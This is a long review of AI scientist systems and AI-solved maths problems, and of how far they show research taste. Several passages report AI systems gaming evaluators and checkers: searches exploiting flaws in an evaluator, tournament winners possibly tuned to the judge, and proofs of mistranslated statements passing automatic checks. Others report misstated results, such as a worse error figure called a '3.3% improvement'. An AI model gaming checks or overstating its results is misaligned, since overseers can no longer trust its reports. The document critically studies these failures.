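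Other limits are harder to fix with a prompt. The Automated Reviewer works from the text of the paper, so it could not detect the overlap between training and test data. Lu and colleagues also validated it on papers written by people, and machine-written papers may go wrong in different ways. The workshop test is the only check against outside reviews of the system's own work. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer placed all three papers below the conference bar. With a prompt adapted to workshops, it placed only the successful paper above the bar. This was correct, but picking one of the three at random would also be correct a third of the time. Even a perfect reviewer of finished papers could help only after the system had run the experiments, whereas research taste is needed beforehand.

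### An independent test of version 1

Beel and colleagues gave version 1 a topic of their own, reducing the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They wrote the template and two seed ideas, and the system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, added ten more. Its literature filter classified all twelve as new, including micro-batching, a standard training technique, and a seed idea on which Semantic Scholar already listed papers under the same name.

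Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. The others made only small changes to the code. The first round of edits lengthened it by 8% on average, and later rounds added much less. The system also drew poor conclusions from its results. It claimed to have made one algorithm more energy-efficient, although training time had fallen only from 116 to 115 seconds and memory use had gone up. Yamada and colleagues found a similar error in one of their own runs, where the paper reported a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

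The system's built-in reviewer rejected all seven papers that the system produced in this test. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, although human reviewers had accepted five of them. The later Automated Reviewer seems to err in the opposite direction, and the choice of language model probably explains the difference. When Yamada and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the reviewer, it wrongly accepted only 3% of the rejected papers but turned down 88% of the accepted ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly accepted 74% of the rejected papers. Because the standard varies this much between models, someone has to set the reviewer's threshold for acceptance.

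Beel and colleagues tested one topic and one small dataset, and models now write far better code than GPT-4o did, so the failed runs are weak evidence about current systems. The unused ratings are more informative, because the designers asked for a judgement of each idea but built a pipeline that ignored it, and a stronger model would not have changed that.

### Drift towards small refinements

By 2026, many researchers had turned to simpler loops that try to improve a metric and don't write a paper. The best known is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An AI agent edits a 630-line program that trains a small language model, runs a short training session of fixed length, and keeps the change only if the result improves. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, about one for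 every 35 attempts. Together, these improvements cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about a tenth.

Critics replied that this was little more than AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy objected that his agent could write any code, search the internet and learn from earlier experiments. But in a Hacker News thread on autoresearch, he conceded that many of the agent's changes only tuned existing settings, and that the models seemed unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively when a problem was very open-ended. He attributed the lack of novel research about equally to the models and to how people used them, and he had deliberately given the agent little guidance. *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* reports similar problems in an earlier trial with several agents. They implemented ideas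 well, but the ideas were bad, and they left out strong baselines and did not control for running time.

The rule for keeping changes probably encourages this behaviour, and would do so even in an agent with good taste. A small adjustment to the current best version has a fair chance of an immediate gain. A new approach often starts out worse and needs several rounds of work to catch up, but the loop discards it after the first round.

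In their ICML workshop paper *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem while studying how a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a room full of obstacles. Their first loop, modelled on autoresearch, kept refining whichever design was best so far. They then built a new system with three remedies. The first is an experiment card, on which the system records its prediction before each experiment and the result that would disprove it. It cannot change these entries afterwards. The second is a set of agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the literature or fixing code. The third is kkanbu, a database of one researcher's preferences and reasoning that answers questions in that researcher's voice. The system consults kkanbu when deciding what to read, what to try next and which results to examine more closely.

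Zhang and colleagues ran the new system with and without kkanbu, and it didn't drift in either case. It refuted its own hypothesis in 20 of 27 completed experiments with kkanbu and in 19 of 27 without. In one experiment without kkanbu, it recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because the card required 3.

The best trained robot also came from the run without kkanbu, with a score of 90.96 out of 100 against 88.48. The system achieved this by investigating two failed experiments. The robot was learning from recordings of an expert program, and the system found that the expert had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. It added sidestepping and braking to the expert's behaviour and trained the same network again. By ordinary standards, the system showed good experimental taste here without being prompted by anyone's stored preferences.

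Kkanbu did change what the system tried. With it, the system ran five experiments on adjusting the robot's behaviour after training, which it never tried otherwise. One of these added a filter against collisions, which raised a trained robot's score from 87.54 to 92.43, although the researchers had picked the best of five filter settings on the same tests. Kkanbu also carried lessons from one line of work to another. Without it, the system diagnosed the fault in the expert separately in seven lines of work before acting on it in one. But the system's hypotheses were right no more often with kkanbu, and some of kkanbu's proposals became the failures that used the most resources.

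A different researcher operated each run, so the operators may account for some of the differences. The run without kkanbu also reflected human taste, because people had designed the card and a scoring rule that rewards success in crowded rooms. Both runs used the card and the specialised agents, so the evidence that these stopped the drift comes from a comparison with the earlier loop, not a controlled test.

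### Better ideas or better execution

Later pipelines clearly execute ideas better, but there is little evidence that they choose better ones. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop in which people choose no experiments after the start. The loop improved all three of its starting training recipes, as measured by an evaluator the agents could not control. However, people supplied those recipes and decided what counted as an improvement.

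Most studies measure only the end product, which reflects both the quality of the ideas and how well the system carried them out. Lu and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models and to papers on which the system had used more computing power. Cleaner code and clearer writing would raise these scores even if the ideas were no better. The *Nature* paper still lists naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures. Experts have rated machine-written ideas separately from their execution, but those ideas didn't come from such pipelines. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) also notes that research pipelines often prescribe a fixed cycle of experiments or a tree search, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model.

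Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, avoided this by comparing each agent with itself. They gave five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, series of three to five related machine learning tasks, normally with 30 minutes per task. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier tasks, and in the other it started each task afresh. The models' weights stayed the same. If experience improved an agent's judgement of what to try, its solutions should have been better when it kept its earlier work.

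Experience mainly made the agents faster. A quarter of the way through a task, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience. Much of the early lead may reflect how soon the agents found a valid solution, because they scored zero until then. Kimi K3, which gained the most, found its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with experience. At a typical final score of 80, that head start would add about 25 points to the average score over the half hour, more than Kimi K3's whole gain of 21.3. The first solutions were hardly better with experience, with average quality rising by 1.3 points for Opus 5 and falling by 1.0 for GPT-5.6-Sol. However, the tasks were short and the experiments quick, so an agent without experience had time to catch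 up by trial and error, which it would not have if each experiment took a week.

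## AI co-scientists that rank hypotheses for laboratory tests

In laboratory biology, trial and error is too slow to replace judgement about which few hypotheses deserve a test. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that results there arrive late, contain noise and usually settle only part of a question.

Some AI scientist systems now help decide which hypotheses to test by ranking their own, and people then test the top-ranked ones. The best known is Google's AI co-scientist, which the company described in a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in May 2026. Nature Asia (2026) announced it together with Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse.

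### The agents

A scientist gives the co-scientist a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints that the answer has to meet. Several agents then work on the goal. In the preprint, they all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, with different instructions:

- The supervisor turns the goal into a plan, assigns tasks and divides the computing power among the other agents.
- The generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a discussion among experts.
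- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It discards obviously flawed ones, checks the others against published work, and splits promising ones into their assumptions so that it can examine each assumption separately.
- The ranking agent runs a tournament between hypotheses.
- The proximity agent estimates how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and to match similar ideas against each other.
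- The evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leading ones. The originals stay in the pool, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
- The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up, adds them to the other agents' instructions, and writes a final overview for the scientist.

The scientist can add hypotheses or reviews during the run. The model's weights don't change, so the system improves its ideas only through selection and the text its agents pass to one another.

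### The Elo tournament

In each match, the ranking agent uses the model to pick the better of two hypotheses. The model writes out a debate over several turns before picking between leading hypotheses, but makes a single comparison for the others. A pool of 100 hypotheses contains 4,950 possible pairs, so the agent has to select which pairs to compare, and it prioritises new and highly ranked hypotheses.

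The results feed into an Elo rating, a number that the physicist Arpad Elo devised to rank chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

which is its estimated chance of winning. After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

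The co-scientist gives every new hypothesis a rating of 1,200. If a new hypothesis is compared with one rated 1,400, its expected score is $1/(1+10^{0.5})$, or about 0.24. With $K=32$, a common value in chess, a win would raise its rating by $32\times(1-0.24)$, or about 24 points, to 1,224, and lower the other hypothesis's rating to 1,376. A loss, the more likely result, would lower the new hypothesis's rating by only about 8 points.

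The winner of each match gains as many rating points as the loser loses, so the pool's average rating stays at 1,200 regardless of how good its hypotheses are. A high rating therefore means only that the model preferred a hypothesis to others in the same pool. Like The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, the tournament uses an LLM judge, but the judging happens before the experiment.

### How well the rating tracks quality

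Google's researchers checked the rating on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the system each question as a research goal and let its answers compete in the tournament. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions, which shows that the tournament gives some information about whether an answer is true. However, these questions have known answers that an expert can work out without an experiment. Choosing between two hypotheses about an untested drug also requires guessing at facts that nobody knows yet.

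Across 203 research goals, the best ratings rose as the system spent more time on a goal. This is weaker evidence because the ratings reflect the judge's own preferences. Later hypotheses might win because they are better science, or because the meta-review agent has passed on the criticisms that lose matches and the other agents have written text that avoids them. AlphaEvolve's users saw something similar when their searches found flaws in an evaluator.

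In a small test on 11 research goals, biomedical experts preferred the co-scientist's output overall to that of ordinary language models, and gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. This is only partial evidence that the co-scientist's own ratings of hypotheses are reliable, because the experts were comparing systems. To check those ratings, researchers would have to test high-rated and low-rated hypotheses from the same run in the laboratory and see whether the high-rated ones succeeded more often. None of the three laboratory projects that Google reported did this.

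### Leukaemia drugs

The first project looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Google's researchers and their medical collaborators chose the disease and limited the search to a list of known drugs. The system ranked candidates, and oncologists picked five from the top. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

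Some evidence already supported these five drugs, so the team also asked for candidates that nobody had proposed for this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, the experimental compound KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

The researchers didn't test drugs from the bottom of the ranking, or drugs that oncologists had picked without the system's help, so the four successes out of eight don't show whether the ranking helped. If half of all plausible cancer drugs would pass the same test, the ranking added nothing. Binimetinib and pacritinib are cancer drugs that block growth signals on which many leukaemia cells depend, so an oncologist might well have expected them to work in a dish.

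*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how much researchers can claim from such evidence, says only that the system generated candidates that received support in vitro (in cells outside the body) in settings guided by experts. This narrow claim seems right because experts made choices between the ranking and the test, so even a much higher success rate would be partly due to them.

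### Liver fibrosis

A group led by Gary Peltz at Stanford used the co-scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The group asked about epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, each naming a protein that drugs could target. The group tested drugs aimed at these proteins on liver organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Two of the three kinds of drug reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells.

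This project gives at least a rough comparison, because the group tested other drugs on the same organoids. The preprint, *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025), reported on 14 drugs. The journal version covers 25, of which five worked: two that the co-scientist had recommended and three already known to reduce fibrosis. If the co-scientist recommended only three of the 25, as in the preprint, its success rate was two in three, against three in 22 for the rest. A random draw of three from the 25 would include at least two effective drugs about 9% of the time. This slightly favours the system, but it is a poor test of taste because the other drugs weren't a rival scientist's best guesses.

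One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved for another cancer. Peltz told PsyPost, in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the output surprised him, although he was writing a grant application in the same area at the time. But a 2021 study by Özel and colleagues had already tried vorinostat on a line of human liver cells, and it reduced the activity of several genes involved in scarring, according to *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, a review of this class of drugs. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were all well established as antifibrotic and that there was nothing new in the result.

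Earlier evidence for vorinostat makes the discovery less original, but the recommendation can still help a specialist who had overlooked that lead. The organoid results cannot show whether the system judged vorinostat to be promising or mostly repeated a published finding.

### The gene-transfer hypothesis

The bacterial project comes closest to a proper test of the ranking, because the answer was known but unpublished. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying cf-PICIs, a family of mobile DNA elements found in many species of bacteria. They wanted to know how these elements cross from one species to another.

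Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. A cf-PICI can make its own head but not a tail. Penadés's group had found that it takes tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria.

The group gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle and some background. Two days later, the system returned five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched the group's unpublished finding. Penadés said that the other four also made sense and that his group had started working on one it had never considered. If the five were about equally plausible to an outsider, a random ordering would have put the right one first a fifth of the time.

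Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the system had received more help than the first news stories suggested. The background it was given included a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group reported that these elements take phage tails to spread. The researchers then thought an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explained how it reached new species. Penadés accepted that the pieces of the answer had all been published and said the system had put them together.

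The system therefore had to take one further step from a published result. Le Page suggested that it may have succeeded because it missed the limitation that had held the humans back. If so, it reached the right answer through ignorance as much as judgement, though knowing when to ignore a field's assumption is also part of taste. Comparing the system's two days with the group's ten years is misleading, because the group spent much of that decade discovering the elements, defining the puzzle and doing the experiments that showed which explanation was true. The co-scientist did none of that work, and the people who wrote its question already knew it had a good answer.

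### Robin

Unlike the co-scientist, Robin also analyses the laboratory results and uses them to propose the next experiments. People still carry out the experiments. According to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International, Robin's three main components are Crow and Falcon, which search the literature, and Finch, which analyses data.

FutureHouse researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed several disease mechanisms, and an LLM judge compared them in pairs. The highest-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that keeps the eye's light sensors healthy by swallowing their debris. Robin suggested helping these cells swallow more of the debris.

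Robin then wrote reports on 30 candidate drugs, and the judge compared those in pairs as well. To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Robin used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each drug $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

Elo ratings rest on the same assumption, with strength measured on a logarithmic scale. Unlike Elo, Robin's method fits all the comparisons at once, so their order has no effect.

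The researchers tested ten of the drugs on cells. One that worked was a ROCK inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme involved in the cell's internal skeleton. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and then a new list of drugs, including ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that ripasudil had the largest effect of all the compounds tested.

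Choosing ideas took more judgement in the first round than in the second. Most pharmacologists would have tried other ROCK inhibitors once one had worked. Selecting the mechanism and putting a ROCK inhibitor on the first list was less obvious, although other researchers had suggested such drugs for wet macular degeneration and related diseases. Ghareeb and colleagues describe Robin's strength as combining insights already in the literature. They claim to be the first only in proposing that ROCK inhibitors could treat the dry form by helping cells clear debris.

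As in the Google projects, nobody tested a list from human specialists or the mechanisms that the judge ranked low. Finch also depended heavily on prompts from experts in the field to give reliable analyses. The result shows that the whole loop can run and produce a lead in cells, but not how Robin's choices compare with a competent pharmacologist's.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, which FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific released in November 2025, works mainly with existing data. A user supplies a dataset and an objective. The system alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours, then writes a report that cites code or a published paper for every statement.

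The evaluation in *Kosmos* (2025) separates calculation from judgement. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports, using a different rule for each type of statement. They checked data-analysis statements by trying to reproduce the main finding with an independent analysis, and literature statements by searching published work. For interpretation statements, they did no new analysis and decided only whether the conclusion was a correct reading of the results in the report.

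| Type of statement | Number checked | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 57.9% |

Overall accuracy was 79.4%, but only 11 of 19 interpretations (58%) were correct. Drawing sound conclusions from results is part of experimental taste, and on this evidence the system is weak at it, though it analyses data well. The sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Interpretations are also harder to check than calculations, and experts may disagree about them more often.

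Edison Scientific said at the launch that Kosmos often follows unproductive lines of inquiry or pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant findings. The company therefore often ran it several times on the same objective, leaving people to pick out the useful work. Kosmos's collaborators credited it with valuable results. The paper presents seven discoveries, three of which reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system had not seen during its run. But the number of runs and findings from which people chose these seven matters as much as the number of ideas discarded in the AI Scientist's workshop test.

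### One strategy out of 108

These projects mostly show what happened after experts had picked from a list. A July 2026 run shows more of what happens before and after the ranking. Elie Dolgin described the run in a *Nature* feature of 24 September 2026, which Infobae summarised in Spanish.

Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked the co-scientist for ways to target MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. Drug developers have tried and failed to block it for decades. By the next morning, the system had reviewed more than 700 papers, proposed 108 strategies and rejected all but one.

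The remaining strategy was to stick together the clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene, rather than dissolve them, until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Dewpoint Therapeutics, which Pertl's supervisor Richard Young co-founded, takes the opposite approach. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said that no one in the laboratory had ever thought of anything like the proposed strategy.

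The users' surprise shows that the co-scientist did not just repeat their opinion, but it is weak evidence of good judgement, because reversing an existing strategy is an easy way to produce an unusual idea and Infobae's account mentions no experiment that tested this one. No one knows whether any of the 107 rejected strategies was better.

Pertl and Overholt had also spent almost an hour correcting the system before it started. It had mistaken the protein clusters for the drug, when they were the target, and had assumed that such clusters always activate genes, although some do the reverse. Without these corrections, all 108 strategies would have answered the wrong question, and the tournament would still have produced a winner because it compares hypotheses only with one another. The researchers had to know enough cancer biology to notice these mistakes. Dolgin's feature points out that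 judging AI-generated ideas may require more expertise than ever, while students get fewer chances to acquire it by doing the work.

Some weeks later, Pertl ran the same request again with the deadlines and budget of a doctoral project, and the co-scientist returned no viable hypothesis. Infobae treats this as proof that the surprising idea survived only until someone asked how much time and money it would take to test. That reading suggests the first ranking gave too little weight to these constraints, which a scientist with taste considers from the start. But the second answer may also have been correct. Well-funded companies have struggled with this protein for decades, so it may offer nothing that a student could finish in time. In that case, rejecting every idea showed better judgement than recommending one.

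## Reports from mathematicians, scientists and AI companies on who chooses the problems

In mathematics it is unusually easy to see who chose a problem, because people often write it down decades before anyone solves it. Deciding to work on a problem is problem selection. Deciding how to approach it is mostly idea judgement, such as whether to look for a proof or a counterexample and which branch of mathematics might supply the tools. AI systems solved many famous problems in 2026, and for three of these problems there are good records of what the system received and what it worked out itself.

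### Three solved problems

#### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about $2n$ pairs. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, which grows only slightly faster than $n$ because the extra exponent shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed $\delta$ can be 0.014.

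OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems to see whether it could contribute to research, so people supplied the question and the model found the method. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Erdős's grid can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with number systems that have richer symmetries, and used known results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew these results well but were surprised that they applied to distances in a plane.

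The model also argued that the conjecture was false, when most mathematicians expected it to be true. This is good evidence of idea judgement. The evidence would be stronger if readers could count the approaches the model tried and dropped, but OpenAI published only an abridged version of its reasoning.

#### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so no second map can undo it.

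Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge credited the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample map by computer and noted that the announcement credits Claude Fable with "work leading to the map". It is unclear from that wording how much of the work was Alpöge's.

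Trying maps at random would hardly have worked, so someone had to choose the approach well. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Terence Tao points out that for a map of this degree, more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients one is free to choose. He also explains geometrically why the example works. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so multiplying the factors sends three pairs to the same product. With suitable restrictions on the pairs, this multiplication becomes the counterexample. Tao's explanation came after the discovery, so it doesn't show how Claude or Alpöge found the counterexample.

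#### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The third problem concerns polynomials that take bits as input and give a value between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is roughly how much the value tends to change when that bit flips. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial has degree $d$ and its values vary by more than a fixed amount, at least one bit has an influence of at least $1/d^c$, where $c$ is a fixed number. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof with $c$ about six.

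The company ran its own research system on an unreleased Claude model. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), a Czech news report, says that the researcher David Turturean built the system, gave it the problem, a conjecture about quantum computers, and checked the results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof's key step was a new inequality, which the system derived by pairing strings of bits.

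Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains where the question came from, and his account shows how much thought can go into posing one. He and Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could be vastly faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Earlier researchers had shown that if a quantum algorithm reads its input $T$ times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the input bits. If such a polynomial always has an influential bit, an ordinary computer can read that bit, look for the next influential one, and continue until the polynomial is almost constant and it can give the likely answer. The number of bits it reads is at most some fixed power of $T$, so the quantum computer's advantage is limited.

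Aaronson and Ambainis had turned a question about computers into one about polynomials, which some specialists then worked on despite having little interest in quantum computing. Physical Superintelligence's system started with the question already formulated and contributed a proof that people had failed to find since 2009. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to the company's system and how much to the model.

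### Famous problems as a record of human judgement

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had recently been resolved. The answer was 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The AI results were not mainly counterexamples either. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

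This is overwhelming evidence that AI systems can solve problems, but it is very limited evidence of whether they can choose them. The ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem, so a problem ranks highly only after someone has posed it and many others have decided, often over decades, that it deserves attention. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A system that works through a list of famous problems relies on such judgements and doesn't have to make its own. The list also excludes good questions that nobody has asked yet.

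OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows that a company needs little problem selection when each attempt takes little computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those it posed. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid service. OpenAI could therefore try thousands of problems without having to predict which ones the model could solve.

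The same release is stronger evidence about the choice of route. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, the model found most of these routes without human guidance, and with far fewer than the million samples that FunSearch used on cap sets. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland would treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can run the model. He questions how much help the model had, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

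The failures would be more useful for studying taste. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not revealed which problems the model failed to solve. With that information, researchers could run two tests that a single announced success does not allow. They could ask a model to rank the 4,000 problems by its chance of solving each, then compare the ranking with the results. They could also ask it which solutions would matter most, then see which ones mathematicians used.

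AI companies have sometimes chosen problems for reasons other than mathematical taste. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing.

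### Systems that change the question or pick their own

The best-documented case of a system moving away from its assigned problem began with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that, for a certain function, all the zeros that carry information about the prime numbers lie on one vertical line. Over decades, mathematicians had raised the proportion of these zeros that they could prove to be on the line to 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

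Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical decisions to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 others looked for new ideas without success. The rest checked the arguments or wrote the paper. The solution combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000 by Enrico Bombieri.

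Claude ended up answering a different question from the one Sumner had asked, but not one it had invented. Mathematicians already thought the proportion of zeros on the line was worth knowing, and they had published the record that Claude needed to beat. Anthropic calls the result an unintended byproduct, so there is little reason to think that Claude compared the two problems and chose the more promising one.

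The episode gives some evidence about another part of problem selection, judging whether a problem is within reach. Claude was sceptical at first that it could make meaningful progress. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", which seems to have helped, and a similar prompt helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Claude had good reason to doubt that it could prove the whole hypothesis in those sessions, but if it had acted on that doubt, it would have stopped before finding the new bound.

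When a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came in November, a person had chosen the starting point. Levent Alpöge, who worked on the proof with Claude, had been trying to combine two ideas that occurred together in a simpler problem. In the announcement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting for combining them and that Claude then far outpaced him. His account is valuable because he was there and separates his contribution from Claude's, but nobody knows whether Claude would have found that setting alone.

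Some agents choose their own problems, though from a list. In late November a French engineering student launched Left to Solve, a website where people's AI agents can choose among tens of thousands of open problems and submit proofs for automatic checking. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many of the problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences and had never attracted much attention. The program checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the problem was worth solving. Some agents produced valid proofs of statements that someone had mistranslated into the program's language. A mathematician interested in the original question would want to notice that, just as AlphaEvolve's users had to notice when a high score no longer meant what they wanted.

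Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July 2026 that people have tried having machines pose their own questions and that the machines are "abysmal" at it, because their questions are either boring or obviously true or false. He also observed that the Riemann hypothesis and Keller's Jacobian conjecture are named after the people who posed them. Buzzard offered no data, and models have improved a great deal since July. Still, none of the results above contradicts him. The AI Scientist generates its own questions within a field, but its best-known paper reported a modest negative result at a workshop.

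### Whether solving problems is the goal

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use open problems to test their models. Their declaration, posted on Tao's blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medallists argue that famous problems have served as landmarks because a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists worry that a rapid supply of solutions will arrive without this work and could destroy a rich source of new ideas.

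If the medallists' declaration is right, an AI system could solve more and more problems while producing less of what made them worth choosing. A company that trained a system to maximise solved problems would then be teaching it the wrong research taste. The medallists also say that people learn to formulate new questions through years of training, and that supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills. If machines solve those problems first, fewer people may learn to choose good ones.

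In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded output. Departments count papers and citations, and postdoctoral researchers depend on their publication lists. He finds it strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The medallists' objection still stands, because output is a bad proxy for understanding no matter who adopted it first. But mathematicians also choose problems partly to produce output, so records of their choices are an imperfect guide to what was worth working on.

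The unit distance result also suggests that understanding can follow an AI solution. Alon, Bloom and colleagues rewrote the proof in a simpler and somewhat more general form. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with a moderate yes, because it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample is another case. But both results were celebrated, and mathematicians cannot give the same attention to each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release.

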